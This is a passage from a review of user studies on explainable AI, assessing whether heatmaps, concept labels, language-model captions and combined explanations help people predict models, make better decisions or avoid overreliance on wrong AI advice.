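| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains the reversal. People who had to predict the AI had to study its explanations, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. Those who only had to judge a meal could accept the AI's advice without that work. The researchers also asked 11 people to judge meals while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, which matches the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them study them more closely than ordinary users do.

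This is a problem for simulation tests as well as ratings, because a person who can predict a model when asked to may not make the effort at work. The differences in average trust were small (0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale), but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They wrote the explanations for a simulated AI, so their findings concern how people respond to a display, not how well any method explains a real network.

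They also report that people judged 74% of meals correctly with advice and an explanation, 68% with advice alone and 46% without AI. The six-point gain from explanations is uncertain because only 19 people saw advice alone. The statistical test also treats about 2,000 answers as if each came from a different person, which makes chance differences between the groups look more reliable than they are.

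In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 1,000 participants' trust in real image networks. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks built to be interpretable: BagNet, which scores small patches of an image separately, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions. The explanations for right and wrong predictions were also too similar for people to tell which to believe. Building the explanation into the network, as Rudin recommends, therefore did not solve the problem of misplaced trust.

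Colin and colleagues object to the comparison between methods because the researchers simplified some explanations to make the task easier, although complexity is part of what users have to cope with. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without the similarity values that the networks use, so they could not follow the networks' decision process. The prototype networks might have done better with a fuller display. Telling right predictions from wrong ones also takes knowledge of the subject, since a person could know exactly how a network identifies birds and still not know which bird is in the photograph.

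### Whether concepts close the gap

If heatmaps fail because they show only which part of an image a network used, naming the concept it detected there should help. Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx, their method for adding names such as "yellow beak" to highlighted areas, with 58 people. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class, such as five features of a hornbill, matched the highlighted area. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, two other concept-based methods.

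This measures whether people recognise a concept, not whether they understand the network. Participants did not have to predict the network's output, and they could match every yellow beak correctly without knowing whether the network would call the bird a hornbill. People still need to recognise a concept before it can help them predict the output.

Liu, Yu and Zhang came closer to testing understanding in *Beyond Attribution* (2026). Their method, UnCLE, uses generative AI to add or remove whole objects in a picture and finds which changes affect a network's prediction. It can then give a counterfactual or a rule, such as a set of objects that guarantees the label "pickup". Eighteen graduate students with experience in machine learning saw a photograph, the network's label and an explanation. They then predicted whether the network would keep its label for each of five edited versions of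 the photograph or, in a second task, whether it would change it.

When students predicted that the label would stay the same, they were right 72% of the time with UnCLE's rules and 64% of the time with importance scores from an older concept-based method. When they predicted a change, they were right 97% of the time with UnCLE's counterfactuals and 83% with the scores.

These questions are about the network, so this is a simulation test, but it lacks most of the safeguards that Hase and Bansal introduced. No group worked without an explanation. A rule about which objects guarantee a label can also contain the answer, since students only have to check whether those objects are still in the picture. The edits were the same kind UnCLE had used to find its rules, so the test does not show whether students could predict the network's response to a new photograph. The percentages also leave out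 every change that students failed to predict. The results show that people can apply a clear rule about one picture, which is a useful but limited form of understanding.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as participants. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these tests can allow both of the old shortcuts. They asked four fairly small language models to predict the output of text classifiers on test cases, half of which the classifiers got wrong. Given only the task description and class names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the true answer would have scored 50%, so on those datasets the language models must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes.

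Explanations made little difference, since so much of the score could come from solving the task directly. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". The average score was 71.2% with both methods. Explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four language models.

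Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this shortcut but allows the other one. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only gave the name behind each label, such as "surgeon" for "Class 0". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real concept-based method. They recommend using this explanation as a baseline in future tests and including more cases that the classifier gets wrong. Real explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and the language models did less well by solving the task themselves.

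## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's prediction improves people's decisions very little. Haag combined 27 articles about experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People who saw predictions with explanations did clearly better than people who worked without AI, but hardly better than people who saw predictions alone. Results vary widely between experiments. In one factory, workers with heatmaps found many more defects, while explanations did nothing to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model.

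### What the two comparisons measure

| Comparison | Participants | Average difference (SMD) | 95% interval | Variation due to real differences between experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions and no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Explained predictions and AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

Comparing users who see a prediction and its explanation with users who see neither mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. Herm's experiment with chest X-rays seems to have mixed them in this way. To show what the explanation adds, a study has to compare users who see both with users who see only the prediction.

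If accuracy varies between people as much as it did in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52 means nearly six more correct decisions in a hundred, and an SMD of 0.09 means one more. In that experiment, too, AI predictions generally made people more accurate at judging incomes and reoffending, but the evidence that explanations added anything was inconclusive.

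Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 gives 0.43 as the value of the prediction, but this is only a rough estimate because the two averages come from different sets of experiments. Some of the AI-only groups, but not all, also saw a confidence score with each prediction. A score can help people decide when to trust the AI, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

Five extreme results account for most of the variation in the second comparison. When Haag removed them, the average hardly changed (0.10), and the share of variation due to real differences fell from 50% to 15%. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but such a large drop suggests that explanations had a similar, small effect in most of the experiments. Haag calls the effect "highly contingent", which describes the five extreme results better than the rest.

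### Better studies, smaller gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, using a standard checklist for randomised trials. Common faults were unclear procedures for assigning people to groups and the removal of participants after assignment. Of the 33 studies in the 27 articles, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The apparent benefit of explanations over AI support alone was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias.

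| Risk of bias | Difference from AI-only support (SMD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

In the most careful studies, explanations led to about one more correct decision in every 200, and this difference may be due to chance. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall average effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag describes the result for the middle group as significant in the text, but its interval includes zero, which contradicts this.

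The low-risk group may include too many studies. Haag overrode the checklist and rated a study low-risk when its only fault was that the researchers had not published an analysis plan beforehand. Such plans are rare in this field, but without one, researchers can more easily report only the analyses that worked. However, Haag found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

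The benefit of explained predictions over no support is not due to weak methods. Studies at low risk of bias had a larger average effect (0.62) than studies with some concerns (0.37), although the difference was not significant.

### No clear winner among explanation types

Compared with AI-only support, feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11 (interval 0.02 to 0.19), similar cases 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attributions differed significantly from zero. The three types did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so the result does not show that feature attributions work better than the other two.

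Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the intervals are wide enough that counterfactuals could slightly help or slightly harm it. The three groups of explanations are also very broad. Feature attributions include "why", "why not" and "how" displays, which medical students had rated very differently. The counterfactual group includes anchor rules, which show what can change without altering the prediction, the opposite of what a counterfactual shows.

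*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about explanations in general. It found that explainable AI improved people's performance, but it found no additional effect of explanations over predictions alone. It covered only nine papers, and Haag suggests that this is why it did not detect the small gain. The two meta-analyses share some articles, and Haag took missing standard deviations from the earlier one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

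*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, reports that Schemmer and colleagues found explainable AI more effective with text than with tables. In their abstract, they describe this as a tendency for people working with AI to do better on text, which could result from better AI predictions as easily as from better explanations.

### Why saliency maps have mixed results

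Müller reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which included a condition without explanations. The results look contradictory at first.

| Outcome reported somewhere in the study | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can appear in all three rows. Suppose doctors with heatmaps make better diagnoses when the AI is right, make worse ones when it is wrong, and take the same time either way. Their study counts once as a benefit, once as a harm and once as no effect. It is therefore wrong to say that saliency maps worked in 55% of studies. The counts also don't reflect the size of each effect, and Müller set no minimum standard of quality for the studies. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of how people performed.

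The review also covers two very different kinds of task. In more than half of the studies, people answered questions about the AI, such as what it would predict or whether it had a bias. Saliency maps helped people detect biases fairly reliably. They had few successes when people had to classify the image themselves, and Müller attributes those to questionable methods or particular experimental conditions. In one experiment, people chose between labels such as "class 1" and "class 2", so the maps were their only clue. Participants did better than random guessing, a very low standard.

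Müller argues that a saliency map helps when the hard part of a task is knowing where to look. People estimating the age of a face got no benefit, probably because they already knew where the wrinkles were but had trouble turning them into an age. Experienced chess players chose better moves with one kind of map, but played worse with two other kinds that highlighted too few or too many positions.

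In other studies, learners who saw maps as feedback during training were later more accurate at telling similar categories apart. Haag's meta-analysis excludes experiments in which people saw explanations only after making a decision, so the small average benefit it found does not rule out a benefit for teaching.

Whether saliency maps help users depends on the task and on whether the AI's prediction is right. When users were asked about the AI, maps helped mostly when the prediction was wrong, because they could reveal that the AI had used the wrong part of the image. Maps helped with questions about the image itself only when the prediction was right. Müller cites a study by Sayres and colleagues in which maps improved medical experts' diagnoses only when the disease was present. On normal images, maps led the experts to diagnose the disease anyway.

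### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

Few of these studies tested experts on their own work. In Müller's review, only about 9% used experts in the subject of the images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested experts on their own work, both with an AI-only group. The gains were much larger than Haag's average.

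The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory, where 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect, such as a missing component. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, and they knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half of them also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They saw a similar score, with or without a heatmap.

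Defects and lesions were rare, so someone who never reported any would have been right most of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of people's accuracy on faulty or diseased images and their accuracy on normal images. Someone who never reported a problem would score only 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
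|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gains in balanced accuracy are equivalent to standardized mean differences of about 1.0 for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Neither group took longer with heatmaps.

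Senoner and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that experts with heatmaps followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones. Only the factory workers overruled more wrong ones, and the AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment. The average worker with a heatmap judged about ten more boards correctly than one without. Overruling wrong predictions accounted for half a board of that gain, and following correct predictions accounted for the rest.

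The radiologists' gain came entirely from cases the AI got right. With heatmaps, they followed about four more of its 45 correct predictions but overruled slightly fewer of its five wrong ones, an average of 2.5 instead of 2.9. This is a sign of overreliance, though a difference this small may well be chance. The radiologists did not find more lesions with heatmaps, but they wrongly reported a lesion on about 23% of normal X-rays instead of 32%.

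The radiologists with heatmaps had a slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI (83.8% compared with 82.2%) because they found 90% of lesions and the AI found 71%. But they judged about 40 of the 50 X-rays correctly, while the AI judged 45 correctly. Balanced accuracy is probably the better guide for a doctor who would rather order an unnecessary scan than miss a lesion. Neither experiment included people working without AI, so neither can show complementary performance in the full sense.

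Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was. Workers who knew that it was right on 97.5% of the boards might have followed it more often without a heatmap. That might have achieved some of the same benefit, since most of the benefit came from following correct predictions. A control group that was told the AI's accuracy would have been useful.

Still, the factory result fits Müller's account well. Inspecting a circuit board depends largely on knowing where to look, and a worker can quickly compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the faultless board. In Fok and Weld's terms, the heatmap made the prediction easy to verify. The radiologists had no faultless picture of the same patient to compare, and a faint shadow can be hard to interpret even after someone has pointed to it. This may be why their gain was smaller and why they did not overrule more of the AI's mistakes.

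### Clinicians and a biased model

The AI in these two experiments was usually right, and its few mistakes had no common cause. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations can protect clinicians from a model that makes systematic errors. According to *The Hospitalist*, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

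Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher when they saw a normal model's predictions and explanations than when they worked without AI. This figure combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. When clinicians saw the predictions of a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

The explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who looked closely could have seen from them that the model was using the wrong evidence.

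The students who noticed the snow in the husky experiment had studied machine learning, and the researchers had asked them how the classifier told the animals apart. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. To benefit from the explanation, they would have had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that it was irrelevant, distrust the prediction and make the diagnosis without it. People who assess a model before a hospital buys it are more likely to go through these steps than a doctor with a patient waiting.

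### Other tests with medical tasks

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from predictions was significant, but the further gain from heatmaps, equal to a fifth of a scan per surgeon, was not. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may account for part of either gain.

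The study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so any explanation that persuaded people to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications and recommend that later studies include different kinds of AI errors.

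### Following wrong advice

Müller found several experiments in which saliency maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance by helping people notice mistakes. When a map highlights an informative part of the image, people tend to infer that the AI is right. In some experiments they copied its errors, especially when the maps were easy to use. People can also miss an important feature because the map does not highlight it.

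A better-looking map does not solve this problem. In one experiment that Müller cites, maps that highlighted sensible areas led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In another, people with maps agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones, when the reverse would have been better.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why this happens. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made an initial judgement, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. Some also saw a SHAP explanation of the advice. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

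Matschak and colleagues counted how often participants corrected a mistake by following good advice (a "positive consultation") and how often they gave up a correct judgement to follow bad advice (a "negative consultation"). In 12 decisions, the average participant made 0.60 positive changes and about one negative change, so the advice caused slightly more mistakes than it corrected.

The paper argues that explanations have two opposite effects. Participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes, once the analysis controlled for their other opinions. But they also considered the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both opinions were associated with more harmful changes. Overall, these participants followed more bad advice.

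Explanations could plausibly cause overreliance in this way, but the experiment only partly supports that account. The researchers could randomize who saw explanations, but not what participants thought of the AI. Participants reported their opinions after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have described it as competent to justify their choices. Showing explanations had a small direct effect. The reported correlations imply that people who saw them made about 0.3 more harmful changes and 0.1 more helpful ones than people who did not. With 200 participants, differences this small could easily be chance.

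Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and one saw a prediction with a confidence score and the model's overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation: similar applications, SHAP attributions, an anchor rule or counterfactuals. Participants read that the model was 83% accurate, but the researchers had chosen applications so that it was right on only five of the eight.

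Decision accuracy did not differ significantly among the six groups, although the researchers had expected it to be highest with SHAP attributions. The confidence score had a much clearer influence. The odds that participants agreed with the AI were more than three times as great when the score was high. In this set of loans, however, the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence predictions, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones.

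Cau and Spano nevertheless say in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy. In their main test, the result for counterfactuals missed their significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.015), and the claim comes from additional analyses they did afterward. These analyses suggest that counterfactuals helped people on the three loans the AI got wrong and made almost no difference on the other five. If so, counterfactuals reduced overreliance, which would be a valuable result. But the baseline is the group without AI, so this would mean that people did better with wrong advice and a counterfactual than with no advice at all. That is surprising enough to need another experiment before anyone relies on it.

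Differences in the AI's accuracy may explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. The strep throat researchers showed only correct advice and reported a gain. Heatmaps helped the factory workers, whose AI was right on 97.5% of boards, more than they helped the radiologists, whose AI was right on 90% of X-rays. Explanations made no clear difference when the AI was right on five of eight loans or half of the cars. Explanations would produce this pattern if they simply persuaded people to follow the AI, as the earlier arithmetic showed. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and persuasion alone cannot explain why the factory workers also overruled more of the AI's mistakes. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the task and display the same.

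## Adding words to a visual explanation

Some people cannot read a heatmap or chart, so the simplest way to improve one is to put the same information in words beside it. People usually prefer this combination and say they understand more. Fewer experiments have tested what they actually understand or what they do when the AI is wrong, and the results are mixed.

### How text could help or mislead

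The beeswarm plot, a common way to show SHAP values for a whole dataset, needs accompanying text. Each row is a feature and each dot is a case. A dot's position shows how far the feature raised or lowered the prediction for that case, its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low, and a thick cluster means many cases have similar SHAP values. A user has to combine all of this to reach a conclusion as simple as "older machines produce more defects", which a caption could state directly.

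Text can also state what a picture leaves out. For example, Xuan and colleagues might have prevented a common misreading in their experiment by adding a note that a chart of feature importance doesn't show whether higher values raise or lower the risk.

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) add an argument from cognitive load theory in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*. People can hold only a little information in working memory, but according to the theory, they can handle more if it arrives in several forms, such as a picture and speech.

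Adding text is risky because fluent text is persuasive whether or not it is right. If a heatmap highlights the corner of a brain scan, a doctor may find it odd and ask why. But a text generator can describe an "irregular border" in the same confident tone even when the scan doesn't show one.

### What people prefer

In *Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021), people with different levels of expertise used explanations to work out how long a news article would take to read. Lay users preferred charts to text but did worse with them, without realising it. Combining the two helped lay users understand, which is a good argument for showing both.

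In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2023), Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested the combination on 262 people who had experienced chronic pain. An app asked them about a recent flare-up, then recommended advice or exercises using rules written by specialists, not a neural network. A chart showed which themes in their answers, such as negative emotions, had led to the recommendation. The text added that negative emotions can make pain feel worse and that mindfulness can help. People may therefore have valued the text more for what it taught them about pain than for what it revealed about the app.

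Everyone first saw either a chart or text, then both together. Among people who started with the chart, 84% preferred the combination, as did 74% of those who started with the text. The combination always came second, so the order may have influenced these preferences.

The ratings are harder to interpret. Participants rated trust, transparency, persuasiveness, satisfaction and usefulness, and the 2023 paper reports a significant rise only in usefulness. But a later journal article, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), reports significant gains on all five, apparently from the same 262 people. Even the gain in usefulness is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper's breakdown by how much people enjoy demanding mental work. When they saw both forms, those who enjoy it rated usefulness 3.9 points lower out of 100, and those who don't rated it only 1.6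 points higher. Participants clearly preferred both forms together, but it is unclear whether seeing both made them trust the app more. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure understanding in the 2023 study, and they warn that lay users can misunderstand a system without knowing it.

The best form of explanation may also depend on the user. In a geography-guessing task, *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* found that users' openness and experience affected which form helped them and the AI do better together than either would alone.

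### Questions with right answers

Robbemond and colleagues measured how accurately 375 online participants rated the credibility of four statements that fact-checking websites had already assessed. Participants gave each statement a score from 1 to 100, and a score counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. One group worked without AI. The others saw or heard an AI system's assessment, which covered how likely the statement was to be true, how many articles supported or opposed it, and how credible the sources were.

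| Form of the explanation | Participants | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 34.1% |
| Charts | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 61 | 49.6% |
| Charts and audio | 57 | 55.3% |
| Audio | 58 | 55.6% |

Charts alone were not significantly better than no AI. Adding text or audio to them helped considerably, but text or audio worked about as well without the charts.

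These figures mostly measure how often people agreed with the system. Robbemond and colleagues built the explanations from the fact-checkers' verdicts, so the system was never wrong, and copying its percentage would have made every rating correct. Participants seem to have noticed this, because accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth. The text and audio also began with the verdict in words, such as "somewhat credible", whereas the charts gave only numbers. The text and audio may have done better simply because they stated the answer. The study had no group with AI-only support to test this.

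*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test of presenting the same information in two forms. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on those pointing to it. It is not a neural network, and experts consider it transparent, but people still have trouble following how one piece of evidence changes the other probabilities.

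The researchers divided 124 people into four groups, which saw text, pictures, both or neither. In one example, the network estimated the probability of an invented skin condition from facts such as whether the patient had used a certain sunscreen. The text described each fact's effect in set phrases, such as "greatly increases", and the pictures showed the same scale in colours, with animations.

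On three types of question, all three kinds of explanation clearly helped, with people who had explanations scoring 0.21 to 0.51 marks more per one-mark question than people who had none. The evidence that two forms are better than one is weaker. Nyberg and colleagues compared text and pictures together with a single form eight times, and report a significant advantage in two of those comparisons. The combination beat pictures alone on questions about how much each fact mattered, and text alone on questions about the route by which a fact had its effect. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.075 for the second result, which is above the usual threshold. However, each group had only about 30 people, and the combination scored higher than either form alone on all three types of question where explanations helped, so a modest benefit seems likely.

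No explanation helped on a fourth type of question, which asked people to reason beyond the display, for example about how a new fact would change the probability of the skin condition. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that participants had too little training for these questions, and there were only three of them. Still, the displays seem to have helped people look up answers more than reason about the network.

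### Charts explained by a language model

A language model can write a caption for every prediction, which would be impractical by hand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used seven published displays, including a LIME chart, a beeswarm plot and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, which together covered five explanation methods. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each image with background on the prediction task, and it wrote a six-part text: what the AI does, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and what it means in practice.

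The 128 online participants saw all seven displays both with and without the text. Half of them saw the versions with text first. After each display, they rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

| | Without text | With text | Gain | Gain, first viewing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
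| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Perceived understanding rose for all seven displays when text was added. The gain was largest for the heatmap of the circuit board (0.53 points), followed by the beeswarm plot (0.41), the two displays that people had found hardest without text. People who rarely used explainable-AI tools gained the most. However, 59% of participants said they used such tools at least weekly, so the sample contained few real beginners.

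The change in ratings varied a lot between participants. About 55% rated their understanding higher with the text, but 26% rated it lower. The median gain was 0.14, equivalent to one extra point on one of the seven displays.

The gain in trust is less certain than the gain in perceived understanding. Participants saw every display twice, so they could probably guess what the researchers were comparing. To avoid this problem, the last column of the table covers only the first viewing, when half of the participants had text and half did not. The gain in perceived understanding was the same, but the gain in trust shrank to 0.10 and could easily be due to chance. This comparison is much less precise, so it does not rule out the larger figure.

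A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured only what people thought of their own understanding. Participants did not have to answer questions about what the charts meant or predict the model's output. Truss and colleagues also report no condition in which the AI's prediction was wrong. Someone who confidently misread the beeswarm plot would have counted as a success, as would someone who came to trust a false prediction.

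The reading times suggest that people felt they understood more without reading all of the text. The circuit board text was about 200 words long, which most adults would need nearly a minute to read. The median time on that page, including the time to enter both ratings, was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 seconds without it. Most participants almost certainly did not read the whole text, yet this display produced the largest gain. In an earlier version of the experiment with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, participants spent almost twice as long on the pages with text, and perceived understanding rose by a similar amount (0.43).

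The texts also did more than explain how to read the displays. The researchers had instructed the model to end with how the explanation helps users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit board therefore included the favourable figures from Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment, which are a reason to think well of heatmaps in general but don't help anyone read this one. Such figures cannot explain the whole effect, because the gains fell only to 0.31 for understanding and 0.21 for trust when the two displays with favourable figures were left out.

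The experiment also had no group that saw a fixed legend, such as "yellow areas mattered, blue areas did not". Herm and colleagues had given medical students a short text of this kind with every picture. A legend might produce much of the same benefit, and it cannot misdescribe an individual case.

Truss and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. They accept that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend testing such systems with comprehension questions and error-detection tasks. Until someone runs those tests, their result shows that generated captions make charts feel clearer. A company could not cite it as evidence that its customers understand the model, because a caption that made people confidently wrong could have produced the same ratings.

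### Putting a network's concepts into words

In the experiments with Truss and colleagues' captions, the language model described a finished chart. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) use one for the harder task of naming what an image network has detected. They start with a method that finds the five filters in the network that contributed most to a prediction, along with the photographs that activate each filter most strongly. Normally, an expert has to work out what these photographs have in common, but here GPT-4o does it. It then describes how each pattern appears in the user's image and combines the descriptions into a summary.

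For a photograph that the network labelled "American chameleon", the summary gave 41% of the relevance to a filter for lizards and 21% to a filter for long green leaves or stems. A heatmap could highlight the leaves but not show that the network was responding to them as leaves. This kind of text could therefore fill the main gap in saliency maps.

Adding words could also make strange behaviour look sensible. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, one of the most relevant filters responded to wooden sticks lying side by side, such as matchsticks, and the heatmap highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o's explanation was that the filter had detected the fries, which supported the prediction because people often serve them with cheeseburgers. That may be right, but the network might respond in the same way to a box of matches, and a user who read only GPT-4o's explanation would have no reason to suspect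 it.

Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to judge the texts for eight photographs. In 75% of the answers, volunteers agreed that the summary helped them understand the prediction, and in 10% they disagreed. They were less satisfied with the descriptions of individual concepts, disagreeing in 26% of the answers that the description identified the highlighted area. People can apparently find a summary helpful even when they doubt some of the descriptions behind it. Kůr and colleagues describe the results as promising for building trust in AI models, but they did not ask the volunteers about trust, test their understanding, or include a comparison without text.

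### When the AI is wrong

Some evidence suggests that explanations written by language models can improve decisions. Truss and colleagues cite a 2026 radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which diagnoses were more accurate with such explanations than without AI support, but that comparison includes the benefit of the AI's own diagnosis. They also report that explanations with step-by-step reasoning led to better diagnoses than the model's standard output. This result is more relevant because it compares two forms of AI support.

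A higher average can still hide harm in the cases the AI gets wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays for which a neural network had suggested a finding, such as pneumonia. They saw only the suggestion for 20 X-rays, the suggestion and a Grad-CAM heatmap for another 20, the suggestion and a written explanation for 20 more, and all three for the last 20. The researchers chose the cases so that the network was right 70% of the time.

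Text alone led to significant overreliance. Adding the heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation.

How the system produced its text helps explain the overreliance. The text generator was trained on real radiology reports and received the network's prediction before generating text. When the network wrongly predicted pneumonia, clinicians therefore got a passage about the signs of pneumonia in the style of a radiologist's report. The heatmap came from the image classifier by a separate calculation, so it could highlight an area where the clinician saw nothing wrong. That may be why the combination worked better, although the experiment did not test this. If so, the benefit came from two sources that could conflict, and a caption that only restates the heatmap would not provide it.

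Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness differs from faithfulness, because a statement can be true of the patient's lungs but unrelated to the network's calculation. An explanation's effect on clinicians depended on whether its quality matched the quality of the prediction.

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
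|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | Clinicians accept a correct prediction | Clinicians doubt a correct prediction |
| Prediction wrong | Clinicians accept a wrong prediction | Clinicians notice the mistake |

In one case, the network wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and these explanations misled participants into agreeing. In another, the network was right that the patient had inhaled foreign material, but its explanations were poor, and participants did worse than when they saw only the prediction. Truss and colleagues also cite a study by Morrison and colleagues in which people picked up faulty reasoning from bad explanations of correct answers and kept using it after they no longer had the AI's help.

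The network in Kayser and colleagues' experiment probably made more mistakes than a hospital would accept, and the researchers deliberately included explanations of every quality. But their results suggest that better writing alone will not make generated explanations safer. Clinicians caught mistakes partly because the accompanying explanations were visibly poor. A system that wrote equally well about right and wrong predictions would remove that warning, as the more accurate language models in Zhu and colleagues' maths experiment tended to do.

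## Showing several types of explanation together

Herm and colleagues showed medical students one explanation of the network at a time and left open whether users would do better with two or more together. A second type of explanation can answer a different question from the first, which a caption usually doesn't do. It also gives users more to read and misread. Few experiments have compared a combination with each of its explanations alone. In the most direct comparison, seeing a pair made people more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The better results come from displays that join two explanations step by step or state what the first one cannot show.

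### Why combinations might help or hurt

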